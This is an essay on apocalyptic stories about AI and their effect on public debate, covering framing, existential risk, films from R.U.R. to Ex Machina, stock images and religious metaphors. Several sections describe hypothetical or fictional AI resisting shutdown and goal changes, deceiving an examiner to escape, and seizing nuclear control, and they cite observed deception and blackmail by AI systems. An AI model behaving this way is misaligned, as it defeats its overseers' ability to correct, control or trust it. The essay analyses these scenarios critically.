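# Apocalyptic stories about AI and their effect on public discussion of AI risk

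## What are apocalyptic stories about AI, and why might they affect debate?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do things people do with their minds, such as answering questions, writing software or making plans. An apocalyptic narrative about AI is a story, image or argument in which such machines bring about the end of humanity or of the present world. Some of these narratives are fiction. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, where the word "robot" first appeared, manufactured workers rebel and destroy their makers, and the *Terminator* films have used a similar plot since 1984. Other narratives make literal claims about the future, in open letters, newspaper columns or researchers' resignation notes. The tendency to portray machines as hostile is partly Western. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) reports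 that Japanese fiction more often shows intelligent machines as friends or tools.

People disagree about how apocalyptic stories about AI affect public discussion. The disagreement is current because, by late 2026, warnings of extinction come from inside the leading AI companies as well as from outside them. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a post by Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend. In it, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report such fears among staff at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI.

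### Five terms

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, held four workshops on AI narratives with a Cambridge research centre in 2017 and 2018. The resulting report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, uses "narrative" more broadly than people do in everyday speech. Its definition, borrowed from literary theory, covers texts, images, spectacles and events that tell a story, fictional or not. An account of a laboratory losing control of its machine is therefore a narrative whether it appears in a film or in a witness's evidence to a parliamentary committee.

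A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some features stand out and suggests how to judge it. In the usual academic definition, from the communication scholar Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993), a frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgment and recommend a remedy, though it need not do all four. Entman's example comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who told people that a disease would probably kill 600 and asked them to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Given this description, 72 percent of people chose the certain option. Kahneman and Tversky also described the same programmes by their deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody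 would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Support for the certain option fell to 22 percent, although saving 200 out of 600 people and losing 400 are the same outcome.

Entman cautions that readers may not adopt the frame of a text, because people notice and remember what fits the ideas they already hold. A researcher who counts pictures of the Terminator in newspapers therefore learns about the coverage, but not yet about its effect on readers.

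An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the category in *Existential Risks* (2002). One example is the impact of an asteroid several kilometres across. A world war with conventional weapons falls outside the definition because the survivors could eventually recover. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Although we now know this was impossible, Bostrom counts it as an existential risk at the time because the people deciding whether to go ahead could not yet be sure. Someone can therefore call AI an existential risk without predicting that it will kill anybody.

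Stigma is a loss of standing that people suffer, or expect to suffer, for holding or voicing a view. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers from a small London think tank, describes how an American think tank called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites" in response to their warnings about AI. Musk and Hawking could ignore that, but a junior researcher who read it might decide to work on something else.

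A taboo is an unwritten rule against raising a subject in a given group. In many offices, for example, nobody asks what a colleague earns. Entman describes something close to a taboo in American politics before the 1991 Gulf War. Leading politicians argued over whether to attack Iraq soon or give sanctions more time, but tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Because journalists treated negotiation as not newsworthy, the idea won few supporters, and politicians therefore felt no pressure to discuss it.

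### Malice and indifference

In the usual film plot, a machine becomes conscious, comes to hate people and attacks them. Many AI researchers worry instead about a capable system that pursues a goal its makers did not intend, without regard for the people it might harm. Such a system could be dangerous without being conscious or hating anyone.

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) contains the best-known example. Suppose a well-meaning team builds a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and mistakenly leaves it with the single overriding goal of making as many paperclips as possible. At first the results may look excellent, with less waste and cheaper wire. But the goal has no stopping point, so the system keeps seeking more metal to make paperclips from, along with the energy, money and computing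 power that help it get metal.

The owners then try to switch the system off. It would make no paperclips while off, so a plan that keeps the owners away from the switch scores better than one that lets them use it. The system also resists having its goal rewritten, because it ranks every option by how many paperclips result, and fewer would result if its goal changed. In Bostrom's version, it goes on to turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. People die because the material they live on and are made of has another use, and the argument does not require the machine to feel anything about them.

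Bostrom picked paperclips because they are arbitrary. His point was that we can infer little about a machine's goals from its intelligence, and that people are wrong to assume it will have the goals a human would have in its place, such as revenge or freedom. Eden compares this to how humans treat other species. Hunters drove the sea mink to extinction though no one set out to exterminate it, and road builders do not hate the ants whose nest they pave over.

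"A machine cannot hate" is a fair reply to the film, but it doesn't address the paperclip case. Yet Eden found that critics of AI risk often attacked film plots as though researchers had proposed them, and that some credited those plots to writers who had taken care to reject them. In Entman's terms, the cause in the film frame is a hostile mind, and the remedy is armed resistance. In the researchers' frame, the cause is a badly chosen goal, and the remedy is to work out how to specify goals and to test the system before giving it any power.

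The contrast has become less clear since Eden wrote. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the older argument wrongly assumes that an AI system will pursue one narrow goal with perfect consistency. Companies train today's models on vast amounts of human writing, and the models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from it. That writing includes science fiction about machines that rebel. Amodei suggests that such stories could shape a model's expectations about its own behaviour and so lead it to rebel, or that a model could develop a personality that people would call paranoid or violent in a human being. This is speculation, and Amodei presents it as such, but if it is right, a machine could act like a film villain.

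Amodei also rejects the reassuring view that a model trained to follow instructions has no more reason to go rogue than a robot vacuum cleaner. He cites deception, blackmail and cheating that researchers have already seen in AI systems. He thinks catastrophe is a real possibility, but that nobody can prove from first principles that it is inevitable.

### Four claims about what the stories do

Commentators make four rival claims about the effect of apocalyptic stories on debate.

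1. They cause excessive fear. Most people know little about how AI works, so they judge it by the products they use and the stories they have absorbed. The Royal Society's workshops concluded that false fears could push governments into regulation that stifles useful research, and could lead the public to turn down technology that would have helped them.
2. They make sound warnings look silly. Amodei's impression is that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices on AI risk rose to the top, using language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", and that a backlash followed in which many politicians stopped listening. Eden had complained years earlier that mockery was making the whole debate seem illegitimate.
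3. They distract from present harms, or they sell products. The distraction argument holds that talk of extinction draws attention from things AI does now, such as biased decisions and the loss of privacy, which the Royal Society notes are harder to turn into a gripping story. The sales-pitch argument holds that a company that calls its product dangerous enough to end the world is also advertising how powerful the product is. Suspicion of motive comes easily when, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports, both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public.
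4. They help people grasp a real danger. Some participants in the Royal Society's workshops thought that fear of nuclear technology had done some good, because it led the people who built and ran it to take safety seriously from early on.

These claims are mostly the judgments of experienced observers. The workshops brought together more than 150 people, from computer scientists to film scholars, but their conclusions came from discussion, and they did not measure anyone's fear. In the nuclear precedent, it is also hard to tell how much of the industry's caution came from stories and how much from events, since the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki came before nuclear power and accidents at Windscale and Chernobyl followed.

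The claims about fear and ridicule can both be right about different audiences, though people often argue as if one of them had to be wrong. A viewer with no other source of information may leave the cinema more afraid of AI. A legislator who has seen the same film may hear a researcher's warning, recognise the plot and stop listening. If 30 out of 100 viewers became more worried and 30 others became readier to laugh at the next warning, the group's average level of concern might not change, and a study that reported only the average would miss both effects.

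Stories can lead the same person to overrate some AI risks and underrate others. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes a "good-story bias". If people base their sense of what is realistic on films and novels, they will overrate the dangers that make a good plot and dismiss the dull ones as far-fetched. Few people would pay to watch humanity die suddenly, with no warning and no heroes, so few such films exist. That makes the scenario feel less plausible than a war against robot soldiers. Someone with this bias could worry about killer robots but dismiss the danger of an AI with a badly specified goal. Bostrom offered this as a supposition and described the research on how people misjudge risk as ambiguous.

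An experiment could show whether the stories cause fear. Researchers would randomly assign people to watch an apocalyptic film or some other film, then ask both groups about AI, and ask again weeks later. A survey showing that keen viewers of such films are more afraid would be weaker evidence, since frightened people may seek the films out. Showing that the fear is excessive would also require some idea of how much fear is warranted. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance to AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. A member of the public who gave the same figure might be misinformed about how this could happen, but it would be hard to say they were exaggerating the risk.

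To test whether apocalyptic stories expose warnings about AI to ridicule, researchers could give two groups the same warning, one with a still from a science fiction film and one without, and compare how seriously each group took it and how much each trusted the speaker. For stigma and taboo among experts, testimony and surveys about what people kept to themselves, and why, are better evidence.

The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms needs evidence of a trade-off. If it is right, people who read about extinction should care less about bias or privacy afterwards, and news coverage of those subjects should shrink as coverage of extinction grows. If concern about both rises together, that counts against the argument. The argument that warnings are a sales pitch needs more than a plausible motive. It needs signs that warnings bring in customers or investors, or documents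 showing that companies issue them for that purpose. Warnings from people who give up their jobs count somewhat against it. According to Stanciuc, Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation prompted Hubinger's post, said he was leaving the industry altogether.

Apocalyptic stories about AI help public debate if people come away better able to explain how a system could do great harm without malice, and if they then act on that understanding, for example by backing a safety law or asking candidates where they stand. Alarm alone is not enough, because a film could make its audience more worried about machines that hate us, which is the wrong danger.

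## How do fiction and images portray dangerous AI?

The machines in famous stories about dangerous AI act out of hatred for humanity less often than the stories' reputation suggests. Some rebel because people mistreat them. Others kill to stop people from switching them off, or carry out an order in a way nobody wanted, which is much closer to what AI researchers worry about.

Stories about intelligent machines are far older than computers. In Homer's *Iliad*, golden attendants with minds and voices serve the god Hephaestus. Greek legend also credited Hephaestus with making Talos, a bronze giant that patrolled Crete and threw stones at invaders. The Royal Society calls Talos the first killer robot. Medieval Europeans told of scholars who built a bronze head that could answer any question. Those tales end in disaster, sometimes with a terrified layperson destroying the head, and their moral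 is that mortals should not have such power.

### Creations that rebel

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) set the pattern for later stories about creations that rebel, although its creature is not a machine. Victor Frankenstein makes a living being out of dead bodies, is horrified by it and abandons it. People drive the creature away wherever it goes, and it takes revenge by murdering Frankenstein's young brother. It then offers to leave human society for good if Frankenstein will make it a mate. He begins the work but destroys it, because he fears that the pair would breed a race that could threaten the human species. He has no evidence that the mate would be hostile, but he stops because he could not undo the mistake if she were. Bostrom's idea of existential risk also rests on the thought that some mistakes can never be undone.

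In *Erewhon* (1872), Samuel Butler imagined a people who ban machinery because machines are improving much faster than living things. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, cited the novel in 1951, before anyone had built a machine that could hold a conversation, when he said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, a factory sells artificial workers that feel nothing until one of its scientists makes them more human. The robots then organise, kill almost everyone, and discover too late that the instructions for making more of them have burned. They are effectively exploited labourers, so the obvious lesson is to treat workers better. Better treatment would not help with Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, because it has no grievance.

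*The Matrix* (1999) begins long after the machines have won. They keep people in tanks and draw energy from their bodies, while a computer simulation of ordinary life occupies people's minds. Humanity survives but has lost its future, so the outcome counts as an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. The machines' use of people as raw material resembles the paperclip story. However, a capable machine would choose a better fuel, because a human body takes in more energy as food than it gives off.

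### Machines with a job to do

In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft bound for Jupiter. HAL reports a fault in a part that turns out to be sound, and two astronauts shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips through the window. It kills one of them and the crew members in hibernation, then tells the survivor that the mission is too important to let him jeopardize it. HAL expresses no dislike of the crew, but kills them to finish its task and avoid being switched off.

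*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) is the well-known film that comes closest to the researchers' argument. The American government gives a computer sole control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain so that no enemy can tamper with it. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two machines link up. When the governments cut the link, the computers fire missiles until the governments restore it. Colossus then ends war by ruling the world and executing people who plot against it. It achieves its builders' goal by means they would never have chosen, and the defences they gave it against enemies now keep them out too.

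In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), kindness leads to a similar result, without a war or a villain. Its robots exist to serve people and guard them from harm, so they forbid every risky activity and operate on the brains of anyone who remains unhappy.

*The Terminator* (1984) shares its premise with *Colossus*. An American defence computer, Skynet, decides that its own side is as dangerous to it as the enemy and starts a nuclear war. According to the 1991 sequel, it does this when its operators try to turn it off. The first film covers this back story in a few lines of dialogue, and the rest is a chase in which a robot with a metal skeleton hunts a young woman through Los Angeles. Most people remember the robot rather than the back story, which is the part that resembles the researchers' argument.

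The danger in *Ex Machina* (2014) is deception. Caleb, a young programmer, visits his employer's remote house to judge whether a robot called Ava has a mind. Ava persuades Caleb that she cares for him and needs rescuing. The employer, Nathan, then reveals that he was really testing whether Ava could manipulate Caleb into helping her escape, the only way out he had left her. Ava succeeds, kills Nathan with another robot's help, leaves Caleb locked in and walks away. The film is not apocalyptic, but it shows why it might be hard to test a system that can work out what its examiner wants to see.

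Films still use the nuclear takeover plot. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), an AI called the Entity seizes the world's nuclear arsenals one country at a time. Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026) suggested that such fiction now feels more real than ever in *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, a radio discussion of killer machines in cinema.

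Luca Guadagnino's 2026 film *Artificial*, which dramatises the rise of OpenAI, presents people as the source of danger. *We saw ‘Artificial’ before everyone else* (Bogen, 2026) describes Andrew Garfield's Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, as a schemer and Ilya Sutskever, one of its founding scientists, as the film's moral centre. *'Artificial' is a Funny Yet Also Terrifying Look at the Irresponsibility* (Magidson, 2026) describes the film as a picture of the carelessness that could bring about "our AI doom". The film is consistent with the researchers' argument, since Bostrom's paperclip catastrophe also starts with a mistake by the builders.

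Taika Waititi's film *Klara and the Sun*, adapted from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel, is about a gentle machine. In the novel, Klara is a solar-powered companion for a sick girl, whose mother secretly plans to have Klara take the girl's place if the girl dies. In *How Klara and the Sun warns of a future where humans compete*, Orlando (2026) reads the film as a warning about people who use AI to replace other people. Klara never rebels, and the harm would come from her doing what the family asks.

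### Sorting and counting the stories

An uprising is only one of the fears people have about intelligent machines. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works and grouped the hopes and fears they found into four pairs, each matching a hope with a fear. The table adds a familiar film to each pair.

| Hope | Matching fear | A film that shows the fear |
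|---|---|---|
| Immortality: a much longer life | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | *RoboCop* (1987): a company rebuilds a murdered policeman as a machine and wipes his memory |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | *WALL-E* (2008): machines do everything for people, who can barely walk |
| Gratification: machines that fulfil one's desires | Alienation: people no longer need each other | *Her* (2013): a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system |
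| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: the machines turn on us | *Colossus* (1970): a weapon meant to protect America ends up ruling it |

Stories about AI tend to be hopeful when people control the machines and frightening when they don't. For example, a robot army comforts the people who command it until they lose control and come to fear it. In a Cambridge lecture, Dihal argues that the hopes themselves create the danger, because a machine that could nurse the sick, run a household or win a war would need enough independence to make choices, and could then choose not to help. A researcher at the Royal Society's workshops had analysed a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles and also found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI.

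*Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021) catalogues 108 robots from 134 films and series rated above 5 out of 10 on the film website IMDb. Seventy-four of the robots (69 percent) were humanoid, and 68 of those could deal with people almost as well as another person could. In a recurring plot, people treat robots cruelly, and the robots rise up to win freedom or equal rights. *R.U.R.* had the same plot a century ago. Saffari and colleagues note that some screenwriters use this plot to write about racism or class.

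Their figures also suggest that most screen robots are not killers. Of the 59 robots in servant or assistant roles, 49 were loyal to their owners. But this count leaves out the machines of the *Terminator* films, which the catalogue classes as soldiers. Counting robots is also a poor guide to plots. *I, Robot* (2004) is about a computer, VIKI, that tries to take over a city, but in a tally VIKI is cancelled out by the film's one sympathetic robot, Sonny.

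The sample is skewed. Saffari and colleagues chose films for their current popularity, and fewer than 6 percent date from before 1980. They also counted each new Terminator model as a separate robot, so the Terminator series supplies six of the 108 robots.

### Strong and weak narratives

The stories also differ in how capable their machines are. Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024), in *Strong and weak AI narratives*, call a narrative strong if it gives machines humanlike or superhuman faculties, such as consciousness or intelligence greater than ours. A weak narrative is about systems that do particular jobs, such as voice assistants, translation programs and chess players. "Weak" refers to the machine's narrow range, and a weak narrative can still have a powerful effect on the public.

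Both fiction and non-fiction include speculative portrayals of AI and ones that stay close to existing technology. Steven Soderbergh's thriller *Kimi* (2022) is about a voice assistant and surveillance technology much like today's. In the same year, Google engineer Blake Lemoine told the press he believed the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, and compared it to a child of seven or eight. Google denied this and fired him, but the story spread widely. Government documents also vary in this way. A European Parliament committee's draft report suggested that people might think of AI as a fifth element after air, earth, water and fire. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, lists particular high-risk uses, such as biometrics and border control.

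Bory and colleagues want weak narratives to be the main focus, because systems already in use raise problems that need attention now. Their argument relied on the premise that every existing system was narrow and that strong AI was found only in science fiction. That premise is now out of date, because a single general-purpose model can write software, do research mathematics and work for long stretches without supervision. A story about a broadly capable machine therefore need not be about the distant future.

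Their scheme also groups together stories that people debating AI risk need to keep apart. It puts both a conscious robot at war with its makers and the paperclip maximiser under strong narratives. A machine with a narrow job can also threaten the world. In *WarGames* (1983), a military computer that runs simulated wars comes close to launching a real one because it does not distinguish between the game and real missiles.

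### Stock photographs and a museum

Most AI is software with nothing to photograph, so picture libraries offer editors images of robots. Participants in the Royal Society's workshops observed that the typical stock robot is a white plastic man with Caucasian features, and they connected this to a history of racist ideas linking whiteness with intelligence. Many British news outlets instead used pictures of the Terminator to illustrate articles about AI safety.

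Robots in the more sinister stock pictures often have glowing red eyes, like those in the Terminator's metal skull. HAL's only face is a red lens. The workshops attribute the repetition to economics, because journalists choose pictures in a hurry and familiar, sensational ones attract the readers that advertisers pay for. As a result, a picture can contradict the article below it. Readers may see a metal skull before they read that an AI with a badly specified goal can be dangerous without a body or malice.

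Better Images of AI, a non-profit project that began in 2021, discourages images of humanoid robots, glowing brains and Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam* with a robot's hand. It offers editors a free library of alternatives by artists and designers. Many of these pictures show the people and equipment behind the technology, which suits articles about facial recognition or hiring software. Articles about extinction are harder to illustrate because there is nothing real to show.

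The Misalignment Museum, which opened in San Francisco in 2023, takes its name from the researchers' term for a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what people want. It presents itself as a memorial from a future in which an AI has killed most of humanity, regretted it and created the exhibition as an apology to the survivors. One sculpture, of two people embracing, is made of thousands of paperclips, a reference to Bostrom's paperclip example rather than to robot soldiers. The museum's joke still depends on the AI having a conscience.

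### Why the Terminator and not WALL-E?

Friendly machines are as famous as hostile ones. Star Wars has R2-D2 and C-3PO, and Baymax in *Big Hero 6* (2014) is a robot nurse. In Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, benevolent computers called Minds govern a civilisation. AI researchers seem to prefer the friendly ones. In *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature*, Mubin, Wadibhasme and colleagues (2019) found 121 mentions of well-known fictional robots in computing papers published between 1973 and 2017. WALL-E was mentioned 20 times and the Terminator twice.

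*Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) describes the dominant stories about AI as split between threat and "myopic solutionism", a short-sighted faith that technology will fix our problems. When people want shorthand for dangerous AI, they use the Terminator, and two reasons for this came out of the Royal Society's workshops.

Fiction often portrays AI as dangerous for both dramatic and commercial reasons. Stories need conflict, and a world where the machines work well and everyone is content provides little of it. Studios also approve films that resemble past successes, so a hit about a killer robot leads to more films about killer robots. The *Terminator* series, for example, had reached its sixth film by 2019.

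Another reason is that many friendly robots appear in films about something else. Saffari and colleagues point out that the main theme of *Star Wars* is neither robotics nor AI. C-3PO works as a translator in a story about people fighting an empire, so viewers are unlikely to come away with a view about whether translation machines are safe. *The Terminator*, by contrast, has a simple message about AI.

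Newspapers also choose pictures to match the subject. An editor illustrating an article about AI safety wants something that looks dangerous, so the Terminator's popularity in those articles is little evidence of which pictures accompany articles on medical scans. The Terminator still represents dangerous AI even though, in the 1991 film, a reprogrammed robot of the same model is the hero and protects a boy.

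### Outside the English-speaking West

The Royal Society found that British editors' default robot is the Terminator, while the usual choice in Japan is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat. An older Japanese favourite is Mighty Atom, known in English as Astro Boy, the friendly lead of a comic that ran from 1952 to 1968.

*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) draws a similar contrast with China, where robots tend to appear as assistants and companions. Fung and Etienne think the rebellious robots in Western media come largely from cyberpunk, a branch of science fiction in which rebels fight governments that use technology to control people. Mainland China was mostly closed to such work before the 1980s, and its early science fiction was mainly translated Soviet stories for children. Fung decided to work in robotics after reading about service robots in a children's book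 in the 1970s.

Politics complicates the comparison, because Chinese media also portray AI favorably in line with the government's national strategy. A cheerful robot in a Chinese newspaper may reflect that policy as much as a storytelling tradition. A shared Buddhist and Confucian heritage also doesn't lead to the same outlook everywhere. Fung and Etienne describe a doomsday mood in Japan that they trace to the memory of the atomic bomb, and Japan has its own cyberpunk tradition.

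Takeover stories also appear in other languages. *R.U.R.* is Czech, and in the 1993 Japanese Doraemon film *Nobita and the Tin Labyrinth*, robots rise up and imprison the people who came to depend on them. One of the closest matches to the researchers' argument is a Soviet film for young people, *Teens in the Universe* (1974). On a distant planet, robots whose job is to improve other robots decide to improve the inhabitants too, by removing whatever seems to stand in the way of their happiness. The procedure also removes the desire to reproduce, and the inhabitants die out.

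## Why is AI described as a demon, a god or a sign of the end times?

People use religious language about AI because it raises subjects that religion dealt with first, such as minds greater than ours, life after death and the end of the world. Most people who call AI a demon or a god are using a metaphor, and some are joking. A smaller number believe that AI involves real spirits or biblical prophecy.

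### What "apocalypse" means

"Apocalypse" comes from *apokalypsis*, the Greek for "revelation" and the first word of the last book of the Christian Bible. CDAMM, an online reference work on apocalyptic movements, describes a type of ancient Jewish and Christian writing in which a divine source reveals hidden truths to a human, often in symbols. In the usual plot, the present world is corrupt and is violently destroyed, and the people God has saved live on in a new one. The Book of Revelation ends in a city without death or pain, so its early readers could look forward to the apocalypse.

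Over time, English speakers came to use "apocalypse" for the destruction alone. CDAMM's examples include a writer in 1894 who mentioned prophecies of "approaching apocalypse" and an American magazine that used the word in 1940 for the war in Europe. People who call warnings about AI apocalyptic usually mean only that they are about the end of the world. A scholar of religion who uses the same word may be claiming that the warnings contain the whole plot, including the new world for the saved.

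### Salvation by computer

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) makes that larger claim about popular science books. He identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. Believers feel alienated in the present world, hope for a heavenly one, and expect to receive purified bodies to live in it. His main modern examples are the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote *Mind Children* (1988), and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

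Moravec and Kurzweil see the human body as what is wrong with the present world. It learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies within a few decades, and the person's knowledge is lost. In their account, a new world begins with the singularity, when machine intelligence rapidly surpasses our own. They expect that by then we will understand the brain well enough to copy a person's mind into a machine. People would live on as software in a virtual world, simulations would bring back the dead, and intelligence would spread until the universe itself could think. God has no part in this, but Moravec and Kurzweil are as certain of a happy ending as religious believers are, because they regard technological evolution as unstoppable. Hugo de Garis, whom Geraci also discusses, writes of building machines so intelligent that they would be godlike.

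These prophecies promise salvation, which most warnings about AI do not. Moravec thought that "antisocial software would sell poorly" and that companies would soon stop making it. Someone who fears extinction may agree with Moravec that machines will far surpass us, but denies that a good result is guaranteed. Geraci's comparison therefore fits AI's enthusiasts better than it fits the people who warn about AI.

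In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) tries to show how far these ideas had spread. In his survey, promoted on robotics websites, 30 percent of robot enthusiasts had read at least one of the books. A committee of the US Congress discussed the singularity in 2007, and *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for engineers, published a special report on it in 2008. This is good evidence that people had heard of the idea, but weaker evidence that they believed it. Most of the magazine's contributors thought the singularity was very distant or impossible.

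Geraci uses Japan to argue that cultures can think about robots in other religious terms. In Shinto, sacred power can reside in natural and manufactured objects as well as in people. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rites for the machines. In 1928, some Japanese people prayed to a golden automaton built to celebrate Emperor Hirohito's accession. People who already see machines as part of the sacred order may have less reason to expect a new machine to overturn it. This is plausible, but Geraci relies largely on anecdotes and says the subject needs considerably more data.

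### Hope and despair

The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied groups that hold such expectations. She distinguishes existential hope, the belief that technology will lift humanity out of its present condition, from existential despair, the expectation that technology will leave people dominated or dead.

Singler's example of hope is a two-day conference that a philosophical society held at a British university. About 60 people came, mostly young men. A speaker she calls E told them they had a duty to phase out suffering in all sentient beings, and that technology could alter people to be happier from birth. The audience brought up Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which a drug keeps the lower castes content. E replied that low mood is linked to subordination, so happier people would be more active citizens. Singler suggested to one group that their search for the ultimate basis of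 "the good" sounded like a discussion of God, which they strongly denied.

Her example of despair comes from LessWrong, an online forum founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone. The forum isn't religious in any ordinary sense, and in a 2016 survey, 84 percent of members who answered a question about religion held no religious views. In 2010, a member called Roko posted an argument there that became famous as Roko's Basilisk, after a mythical creature whose gaze is deadly.

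The argument starts from a future superintelligence that could end human suffering. More people would die with every delay in building it, so it would want people in the past to have worked as fast as possible. It might therefore punish anyone who had known it was possible but had not helped, because the threat of punishment would have motivated them to help. It could punish even people who had died, by tormenting simulated copies of them. Reading the argument would put someone at risk, because they could no longer plead ignorance. Yudkowsky banned the topic and wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. Forum members compared it to the hell they had heard about in Sunday school, and to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the stakes are eternal.

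Singler concludes that hope and despair both come from anxiety. E's listeners wanted a new kind of human because they found the suffering and death of present humans intolerable. People with either outlook also call on others to act, as prophets traditionally did. Her cases show how religious patterns can reappear among people who reject religion, but the Basilisk is a poor guide to what most AI researchers fear. It rewards the faithful and punishes the disloyal, much like a jealous god, whereas Bostrom's paperclip maximiser would treat people the same whether or not they had helped to build it.

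### Does the resemblance make the warnings false?

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) divides the religious plot into six stages: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. In Thelot's AI version, people lose their jobs, a superintelligence with the wrong goals threatens everyone, and the researchers who work out how to control it become the saviours. From this resemblance, Thelot infers that the warnings about AI matter less for policy and are more interesting as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

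The inference fails on Thelot's own example of a rescue without God, in which scientists divert an asteroid at the last second. A warning about an asteroid would fit the plot well, but large asteroids have hit the earth, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small one to practise changing its path. Astronomers find out whether an asteroid is coming by tracking it. Similarly, whether an AI system would resist its owners depends on how the system works, and people can investigate that without asking whether the worry sounds like the Book of Revelation.

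The parallel is also looser than it looks. In Revelation, the tribulation is a necessary step towards certain victory. A researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction and wants a treaty to prevent it thinks the disaster is neither necessary nor certain, and may not expect a paradise. Thelot gets all six stages by combining Kurzweil's hopes for digital immortality with other people's fears of extinction. Some people have both the hope and the fear, but many have only one.

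Geraci doesn't draw Thelot's conclusion. He leaves open whether the promises of Moravec and Kurzweil are true, saying that they shape public discussion "whether or not they are plausible". The resemblance is still a reason to check AI forecasts for mistakes that religious forecasters have often made, such as being certain of the outcome and expecting it within their own lifetime. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* reports that Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that there would be no clear distinction between humans and computers by 2019. That prediction was wrong. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence by 2030 at the latest, a deadline that has not yet passed.

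*The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Singler and Watts, 2024) calls AI a millenarian project, meaning one that looks forward to a total transformation of the world, because its goal of matching human intelligence always seems to lie in the future. This observation quickly became dated, because general-purpose AI systems already do much of what people once assigned to that future, while believers waiting for the second coming have no partial results to point to.

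### Demons, masks and golems

Stories about magic suit AI because many of them describe a power that does what its user asked for rather than what the user wanted. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control systems, saw this early. His 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.* takes its title from the golem of Jewish legend, a clay figure brought to life by sacred words. According to Arc, a magazine about religion and politics, Wiener compared the misuse of automatic machines to the sin of sorcery, whether the aim was personal profit or nuclear war. He also retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple use a magic charm to wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory.

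The best-known example is Elon Musk's remark at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014: "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." Scripps News' *Elon Musk On AI* reports that he went on to describe the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. Musk was mocking overconfidence. Silicon Republic quotes a more sober part of his answer, in which he called for great care and leaned towards regulatory oversight. The demon made the headlines, including Kedmey's (2014) *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. Musk helped to found OpenAI the following year, which suggests that he did not mean the demon literally.

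In December 2022 a Twitter user called Tetraspace drew two shoggoths as a joke about language models, the systems behind chatbots. Shoggoths come from H. P. Lovecraft's 1930s horror fiction, where they are shapeless creatures covered in eyes, bred as slaves by an alien race that they later turned on. The first drawing stood for a model trained only to predict text. The second showed the same monster holding up a small smiley-face mask, and stood for a model also trained on human ratings to be agreeable. AI researchers took up the picture, and it appeared on stickers and tote bags. Tetraspace told the *New York Times* that the drawing didn't necessarily mean that the model was evil or conscious, only that its true nature might be unknowable.

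The joke's serious technical point is that a chatbot's friendly manner comes from a late stage of training and may be a poor guide to what the earlier stage produced. The drawing exaggerates this by implying that the later training changes only the surface. Experiments are needed to find out how deep the changes go.

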